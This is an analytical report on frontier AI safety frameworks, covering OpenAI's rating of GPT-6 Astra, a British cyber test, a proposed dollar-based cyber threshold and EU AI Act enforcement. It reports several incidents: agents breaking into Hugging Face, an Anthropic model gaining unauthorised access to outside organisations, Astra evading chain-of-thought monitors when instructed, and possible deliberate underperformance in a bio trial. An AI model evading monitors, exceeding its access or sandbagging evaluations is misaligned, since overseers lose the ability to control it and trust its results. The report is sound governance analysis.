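| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model | Paused work that did not meet its new controls and continued the rest | Partly followed |
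| Specify safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Described its new controls and what they should prevent, without setting a pass mark | Hard to judge |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption, monitoring and alignment tests before internal use | Followed, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Update the framework before a model becomes Critical (an expectation) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra under the old thresholds | Expectation not met |
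| Send a Safeguards Report to the Safety Advisory Group, then let leadership decide | Did so, and published a summary of the report | Followed |
| Publish test results | Published a long system card on the day of release | Followed |
| Use outside testers if needed and available | Used Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio and four companies that tried to bypass the safeguards | Followed |

On a plain reading, "halt further development" means stopping all development, which OpenAI did not do. The company could argue that the instruction did not apply until it confirmed the rating on 1 September. But it wrote in its May framework that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and by that practice the instruction applied from 7 August.

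OpenAI could also say that the halt ended as soon as it specified new safeguards, and that it listed them on 7 August. This defence fits the wording better, but under that reading a company could announce a dangerous capability and end the resulting halt the same day by publishing a list of safeguards. The only real limit on development would then be the separate duty to have sufficient safeguards in place, and OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

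OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the slowdown, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It is difficult to say how much of this the framework caused. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training as a response to that incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The clearest effect of the rating was the wider monitoring of Astra, which OpenAI introduced on 7 August because the model might be Critical.

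### Were the safeguards sufficient?

The system card gives some good reasons to think that Astra was safer to release than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyberattack requests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. The four companies that tried to bypass Astra's safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The public version completed only 2.4% of requests to write code demonstrating that a flaw was exploitable, while Astra completed 92% for vetted security researchers with special access.

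OpenAI did not state a minimum that Astra had to reach for any of these figures, although the framework calls for it to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. It reported the 91.5% refusal rate without saying what rate would have delayed the release. That figure also covers only the model itself. Other systems check the model's inputs and outputs, so an attacker who got past a refusal would not necessarily have succeeded.

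The evidence on monitoring was less reassuring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra did not try to attack the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in more than half of the cases. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that such results do not show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI therefore relied on a kind of monitoring that it had found to be weakening in its own tests, and the framework did not specify whether that was acceptable.

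### The British test

In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. The strongest outside support for both ratings came on 1 December from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Experts spent five months on it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

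Unlike many cybersecurity tests, Zero Energy had no flaw planted for the model to find, and its designers had reviewed its security as they would for a real network. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and use a route of attack by itself.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |
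| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), gives a median cost of $168. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

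The number of runs cannot make up for problems that affected all of them. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

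OpenAI rates what a model can do before safeguards restrain it, so the missing safeguards do not weaken the case for the rating. The setup error is a better objection, because nobody can tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without it. The test supports one half of OpenAI's definition, that the models can plan and carry out a whole attack on a hardened target, but one simulated network cannot establish the other half, that they can find flaws in "many" real ones. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, but it published that view almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, too late to influence OpenAI's decision.

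### Outside assessors

Version 2 lets OpenAI decide when a release needs outside testers. In November 2026, the company announced a more regular arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Four organisations have agreed to work as embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings.

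Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. This arrangement goes well beyond what the company promised in 2025.

The power to redact is reasonable for some material, such as details of an unfixed flaw, but it becomes a problem if readers cannot tell whether the missing passages would change the conclusion. METR dealt with this in its October review of Anthropic by explaining how the withheld examples had affected its judgement. OpenAI's assessors could do the same if their agreements allow it.

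Even a short delay could matter a great deal, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after confirming its rating. An unfavorable report published a month later would reach the public when the model was already in use. The framework gives assessors no power to stop a release and leaves that decision to the chief executive and the board.

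## Putting a number on the cyberattack threshold

OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra applied only to OpenAI. If Anthropic had built a model with the same hacking skills, Anthropic's policy would have required no particular safeguards, because that policy has no cyberattack threshold. Google DeepMind has a threshold, but its wording differs so much from OpenAI's that a model could cross one threshold without crossing the other.

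*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes comparing thresholds in a common unit, the expected dollar value of the harm a model would add in a year. Its four authors had to guess many of the inputs.

### Three companies, one danger

| Company and level | What the model can do | What the policy then requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
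| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add "expected harm at severe scale" | Release only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable |
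| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | No threshold | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

Anthropic came closest to a threshold in version 2.2 of its policy, which described models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" but said that the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the subject in version 3.0 in February 2026 without settling either question. That same month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) listed advanced cyber threats as a key risk in every member's framework, including Anthropic's.

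OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, so an evaluator can test a model on a hardened network. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its threshold on the harm added compared with a world without generative AI, which an evaluator can only estimate. A model that automated break-ins at reasonably well-defended companies would reach OpenAI's High level, but it might stay below Google DeepMind's threshold if the resulting damage fell short of "severe scale".

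According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind arrived at its wording by studying past high-impact attacks, working with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and considering how far AI could reduce those costs. A percentage reduction in cost would make a usable threshold, but the framework doesn't give one.

Google DeepMind's framework also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn that a model is approaching the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, ConductAtlas' summary of the company's own document. The framework doesn't define either point precisely enough for an outsider to work out how close the model came to the critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes several changes in the current version but criticises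 its continued reliance on internal judgement.

Two models released in April 2026 show the effect of these differences. Both were tested on TLO, a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs. OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and opened a separate access programme for vetted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the model met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its policy did not require any in response to this result.

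### The method

Expected harm is the average harm over many possible versions of a year, weighted by how likely each is. For each route of attack, the paper multiplies three quantities:

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

It then subtracts the expected harm without AI and adds up the differences:

ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ] with AI − E[Hⱼ] without AI)

Finally, it adjusts the total for how openly the developer releases the model:

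Added harm under release condition r = sᵣ × ΔE[H]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| j | A route of attack, such as phishing or ransomware |
| Nⱼ | Attempts by that route in a year |
| Pⱼ | Probability that an attempt succeeds |
| hⱼ | Average harm from a successful attempt, in dollars |
| E[Hⱼ] | Expected yearly harm from that route |
| Σⱼ | Sum over all routes |
| ΔE[H] | Expected yearly harm that AI adds |
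| r | Release condition, such as downloadable weights or access for vetted users only |
| sᵣ | Exposure under that condition, where ordinary public access equals 1 |

Downloadable weights get an s of 2, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Access for vetted users gets a value far below 1. In the detailed calculation, s also varies with the type of attacker, since a government agency can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can.

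### A worked calculation

The baseline is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with global spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound because many victims never report the crime.

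The paper divides the $500 billion among ten routes. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success:

50,000 × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

It then assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, would lead to 10% more attempts. It takes the success rate of those extra attempts from the model's six successes in ten TLO runs:

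5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The same calculation for all ten routes gives the following totals.

| Type of attacker | Baseline harm | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill criminals (phishing, common malware) | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled groups attacking large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
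| Elite groups using unknown flaws or attacking suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attackers of critical infrastructure or whole countries | $30 billion | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Phishing contributes the most. The paper assumes 16 million extra attempts, of which 12% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. None of those crimes is anything like the catastrophe the companies' frameworks describe.

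The calculation also counts only extra attempts, although the general formula would include any help that AI gave to existing attackers. If the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, that would add $20 billion, more than the extra attempts do.

The model also leaves out how AI can help defenders find and fix flaws, an omission that pushes the total up rather than down. If defensive AI completely cancelled the gains to the two least sophisticated groups, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

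### How far the answer moves

Every figure in the calculation is proportional to the baseline. The columns below use the bottom, middle and top of the baseline's 90% interval.

| Release condition | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
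| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these results with $1 billion a year, taking the dollar amount from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. Its firmest conclusion is that the estimated damage from public access exceeds this figure at every baseline. That conclusion has limited value because SB 53 refers to $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of mostly small crimes. One billion dollars is also only 0.2% of the central baseline, so almost any tool that criminals found useful could add that much damage.

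Most of the $67.9 billion total doesn't depend on TLO, the only test of the model's abilities used in the calculation. At GPT-5.5's TLO success rate of 20%, the total falls to $55.9 billion. For a model that never completes the attack, it is still $49.9 billion, because the calculation keeps the phishing and fraud assumptions chosen for Mythos Preview. A weaker model would probably help less with phishing and fraud, but the paper has no measurement of how much less.

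The result for vetted users is more useful, because it could change a decision about a release. At the central baseline, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion. The paper's assumptions put vetted access at about 0.5%, so it passes. One of those assumptions is an exposure of 0.9% for skilled groups attacking large companies, a value nobody has measured. If that figure were 5%, the total added harm under vetted access would rise to about $1.05 billion, and vetted access would fail.

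### A threshold based on a test

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends a minimum standard: a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete TLO at all, using a fixed set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). This standard is separate from the dollar figure, which the paper does not propose using to decide releases. Models did better with more tokens and showed no sign of levelling off, so a company that tested its model on a tenth of the budget might see no successes and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

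This rule is much easier to check than any of the three companies' wording, but it has a statistical flaw. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, the paper requires the lower limit of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval it specifies, a single success always meets that condition, because a model with no chance of success could never produce one. For example, one success in ten runs gives a lower limit of about 0.25%.

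Requiring a lower limit of at least 5% would fix this. Mythos Preview would meet that requirement, with a lower limit of about 26%, but GPT-5.5, at 2.5%, would not. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The paper defends zero as the dividing line partly because the first successes came when OpenAI and the AI Security Institute each identified a meaningful change in capability. OpenAI's earlier High rating for GPT-5.3 Codex weakens that argument, because that model failed all ten of its TLO runs. Under the proposed minimum, OpenAI could have waited longer before giving a High rating.

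The TLO rule is also unlikely to separate the leading models any longer, because by December both versions of Astra had beaten the institute's much harder Zero Energy network in every completed run. To allow for this, the paper proposes higher levels, including one based on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws. The best models had solved about 20% of those tasks when the paper was written, but it does not specify what score should trigger the higher level.

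### Why biology has no number yet

The same formula could in principle cover biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars. Researchers can check their cyberattack estimates against records of breaches and known software flaws. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts in the modern era is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three quantities, but they have no past attacks to check the estimates against.

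The paper divides an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the six stages. If AI raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, the overall probability doubles. But it still cannot exceed 1% if the attacker has only a 1% chance of preparing the agent correctly.

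That limit is less reassuring when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If there are three independent ways to acquire an agent, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Laboratory automation could also weaken the physical barriers.

Existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already score well. Anthropic's trials, which measure how much its models help experts write protocols, come closest to testing the full process. Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. A model might also have recognised the trial and deliberately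 helped less.

The paper therefore describes what a biological threshold would need but doesn't set one. Experts would have to estimate how much a model helped at the acquisition, preparation and delivery stages, and those estimates don't exist yet. A simulation would then combine the estimates, and the threshold might apply if it showed that the model at least doubled the attacker's chance of success.

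### AI research by trend

For automated AI research, the paper drops expected harm altogether, because there is no precedent from which to model it. It proposes a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. It measures progress with Epoch AI's ECI, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The rate of progress is:

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

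Here C₁ and C₂ are the scores of an earlier and a later model from the same company, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. A company crosses the threshold when r is at least five times r₀, the rate in a fixed earlier period.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the index in November 2025, and 134 days later Mythos Preview scored 161, an increase of 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate was 16.4, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which did not cross the threshold. Anthropic's version uses a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch AI's.

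The paper presents its rule as a common denominator of the three companies' thresholds. The proposed threshold is three months at five times the usual rate, which produces 15 months of progress, or 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling over a year, also produces 12 extra months. But the two rules are equivalent only when each is just met. A company that advanced at four times the usual rate for several years would gain far more than 12 extra months without ever crossing the proposed threshold.

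The trend also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration, since a company could progress faster by buying more computing power. The authors reply that rapid progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. That is a reasonable case for limiting the speed of progress, but such a limit is a different commitment from one about automated research.

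### Whether estimated inputs are worth publishing

The $67.9 billion figure in the cyber calculation is an estimate, though it looks like a measurement. The authors chose the number of attempts, the success rates and the harm per attack so that the ten routes would add up to $500 billion. They estimated the exposure values themselves and give no source for them. They did not run the simulation that would have shown how uncertainty in all the inputs affects the total. A company using this method for its own model could choose an exposure value that made the release look safe, then present the result as a calculation.

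The paper acknowledges these weaknesses, and its best defense is that outsiders can audit stated assumptions. For example, the paper takes the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies from TLO, but it also estimates the same rate by multiplying the probabilities of each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the estimated harm added by skilled groups from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. Readers can see both figures and ask which is closer to the truth. Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" may rest on equally uncertain assumptions, but nobody outside the company can find them.

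An auditor could also replace some of the guesses with measurements. For vetted access, the auditor would test how often people with false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the safeguards and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Companies hold much of this information, but according to the paper, no existing body could both demand it and enforce a shared minimum. Until one can, the dollar figure is too uncertain to serve as a threshold. The TLO rule is more useful despite its flaws, because changing the invented inputs would not change whether a model had completed the attack.

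## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand safety information from AI developers and to fine those that break the EU's AI Act. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could therefore collect some of the measurements missing from estimates like the cyberattack figure. But it has no common risk limit to enforce, because the Act and its code of practice let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

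The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents.

### How a model comes under the strictest duties

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to judge directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs meets this standard. The Commission's online text of the rule, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still gave that figure after legislators amended the Act in July 2026.

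A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers plan large training runs and reserve computing power in advance. The duty can therefore begin before training ends, and an auditor could compare the date of the notice with the company's computing contracts.

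The presumption can be wrong in either direction. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can contest it by showing that the model's capabilities do not create a systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties do not apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model), the training data and the computing power used. Only one criterion has a cut-off. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission still has to weigh that against the other criteria, so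 a designation is harder to predict than the result of the 10²⁵ rule.

### Estimating a model's training computation

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation from the size of the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of FLOPs, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

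For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs is 10% below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. But the Act counts cumulative training compute, so if the developer spends another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

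An auditor could check such a figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% of full speed, they perform:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

At 35% of full speed, the total would be 9.1 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. The estimate is good enough for most models, but a developer whose model is close to the threshold could dispute it.

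The larger problem is that the threshold measures training compute instead of capability. If better methods make computing three times as effective each year, as in an example in Anthropic's policy, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs using 1.1 × 10²⁴. The presumption would not cover the newer model. It also does not account for anything that makes a finished model more capable without further training, such as better software tools or more computing power for each answer.

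The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the figure as an initial threshold that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. For now, it mainly determines which companies must do the more detailed assessments in the code of practice.

### The code of practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

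| Step | Numbers and dates | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | Finished within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release; sent to the AI Office within five business days; reviewed every 12 months | "State-of-the-art" content |
| Identify risks | Four compulsory risks | "Appropriate" scenarios for each |
| Set acceptance criteria | At least one risk tier that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins; an "appropriate" safety margin |
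| Evaluate the model | At least five random samples from each relevant test | "State-of-the-art" methods |
| Add safeguards | Checks at least every six months on who can access unreleased weights | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" protection |
| Use outside evaluators | Public search of 20 business days, as an example | "Adequately qualified" evaluators |
| Report to the AI Office | By the date of release, with up to 15 more business days in some cases; updated every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Whether the justification is good enough |
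| Report serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | "Exceptional circumstances" that excuse a delay |

The framework must explain when the company will run extra tests during development and which safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The AI Office can later compare that forecast with what happened. Each new version of the framework needs a log of what changed and why.

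The four risks that companies must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. Most of the voluntary frameworks contained no promise to look for other risks.

For each compulsory risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. The published policies of two signatories appear to have gaps. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation. Either company may have defined the missing tiers in documents it sent to the AI Office, but the public cannot tell because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

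A company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. The rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are careless.

The code's evaluation rules require testers to draw out at least as much ability from a model as a relevant attacker could, and they give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. The company must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can do so in words. The code gives "moderate" as one example of a rating, so a company can complete the assessment without stating a numerical probability.

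The code is more specific about security than about misuse. Companies must plan for theft by insiders and by outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. An auditor could hire such a team and see whether it got in. For misuse, the code lists possible safeguards, such as filtering a model's answers, but sets no minimum success rate for them.

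### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Signatories must have independent evaluators test a new model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A company could exploit the second exception by offering evaluators unattractive terms, although it would have to explain the failed search to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty.

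After release, a company must also give some outside evaluators free access to its model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is an improvement, but a company can still sell a model for six weeks before the public learns of a flaw.

The duties on serious incidents have the clearest deadlines in the chapter:

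| What the model helped cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

The company must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadline for the first report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company could delay reporting by not looking for incidents. To prevent this, the code requires signatories to check sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media.

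### What "appropriate" means here

The word "appropriate" appears throughout the chapter, and Samwald and colleagues define it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet that standard through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company's safeguards fall short of its competitors' safeguards.

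The code's definition of best practice is weak because it relies on what providers of these models accept as best. If every company used the same poor test for loss of control, that test could count as best practice. In most cases, the code expects companies to meet a higher standard, the state of the art, which refers to the forefront of research. An outsider would still need considerable expertise to show that a company had fallen behind.

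### Who signed, and what refusal means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, many of them small developers to which the safety chapter may never apply. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The twelve companies with published frameworks divide as follows:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
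| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list | G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia |

Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025. The absence of the other four is weaker evidence, since a company may have no model that meets the threshold or none on the EU market. Mistral signed the whole code but had still published no safety framework in July 2026. This may not be a breach, because only companies that have a model with systemic risk must write one, and a company can sometimes give its framework to the AI Office without publishing it.

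A company may refuse to sign the code, but it must then show by other means that it complies with the Act, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Unlike harmonised European standards, the code cannot create a legal presumption that a company complies.

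The practical difference between signing the code and not signing it is clearest for incident reports. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines in days, including five days for a cybersecurity breach. If a signatory reports a breach after three weeks, the AI Office can point to the missed deadline. Meta didn't sign the code, so the AI Office would have to argue that three weeks was an undue delay, though it could use the code as a guide to what is reasonable.

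### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's new powers did. It left the 10²⁵ threshold and the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, although news coverage often described it as a delay to the Act.

| Subject | Before | After |
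|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | Due in August 2026 | Due in December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2026 |
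| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
| Codes of practice | Commission could approve them through an implementing act, a form of binding EU rule | Commission only assesses whether they are adequate |

The amendments weakened the rule on staff knowledge, which already applied, and made it harder to test. An inspector could previously have checked whether employees knew enough, but a company can now comply by offering a course, whatever its staff learn. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, is therefore too generous in concluding that legislators rolled back nothing already in force.

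The removal of formal approval for codes of practice matters more for the largest developers. Legislators reasoned that approval was unnecessary because the codes have "limited legal effect". Without it, the Commission has one fewer way to give the safety chapter more legal force, although it can still enforce the underlying duties.

The omnibus also expanded what the AI Office supervises. The office already supervised AI products whose maker had also built the underlying model. It now also supervises products from other companies in the model maker's corporate group, with some exceptions, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The text says that the Commission should give the office "adequate" staff and money but sets no figure for either.

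### The AI Office's powers and first cases

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists four AI Office powers that took effect on 2 August. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

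The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a large developer, the power to remove a model from the EU market is probably a greater threat than the fine.

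Using these powers requires staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could read a few dozen company reports, but repeating the tests in those reports would be much more work.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

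Its first test case concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

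By late November, the Commission wanted more information, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had found in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open them in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. There is no public record of the AI Office using its powers to fine a developer or withdraw a model.

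Any case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies may still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The code supports the Commission's position, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. But the code is a voluntary guide to the Act and cannot extend it. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may have little power over a dangerous model that a company is still testing.

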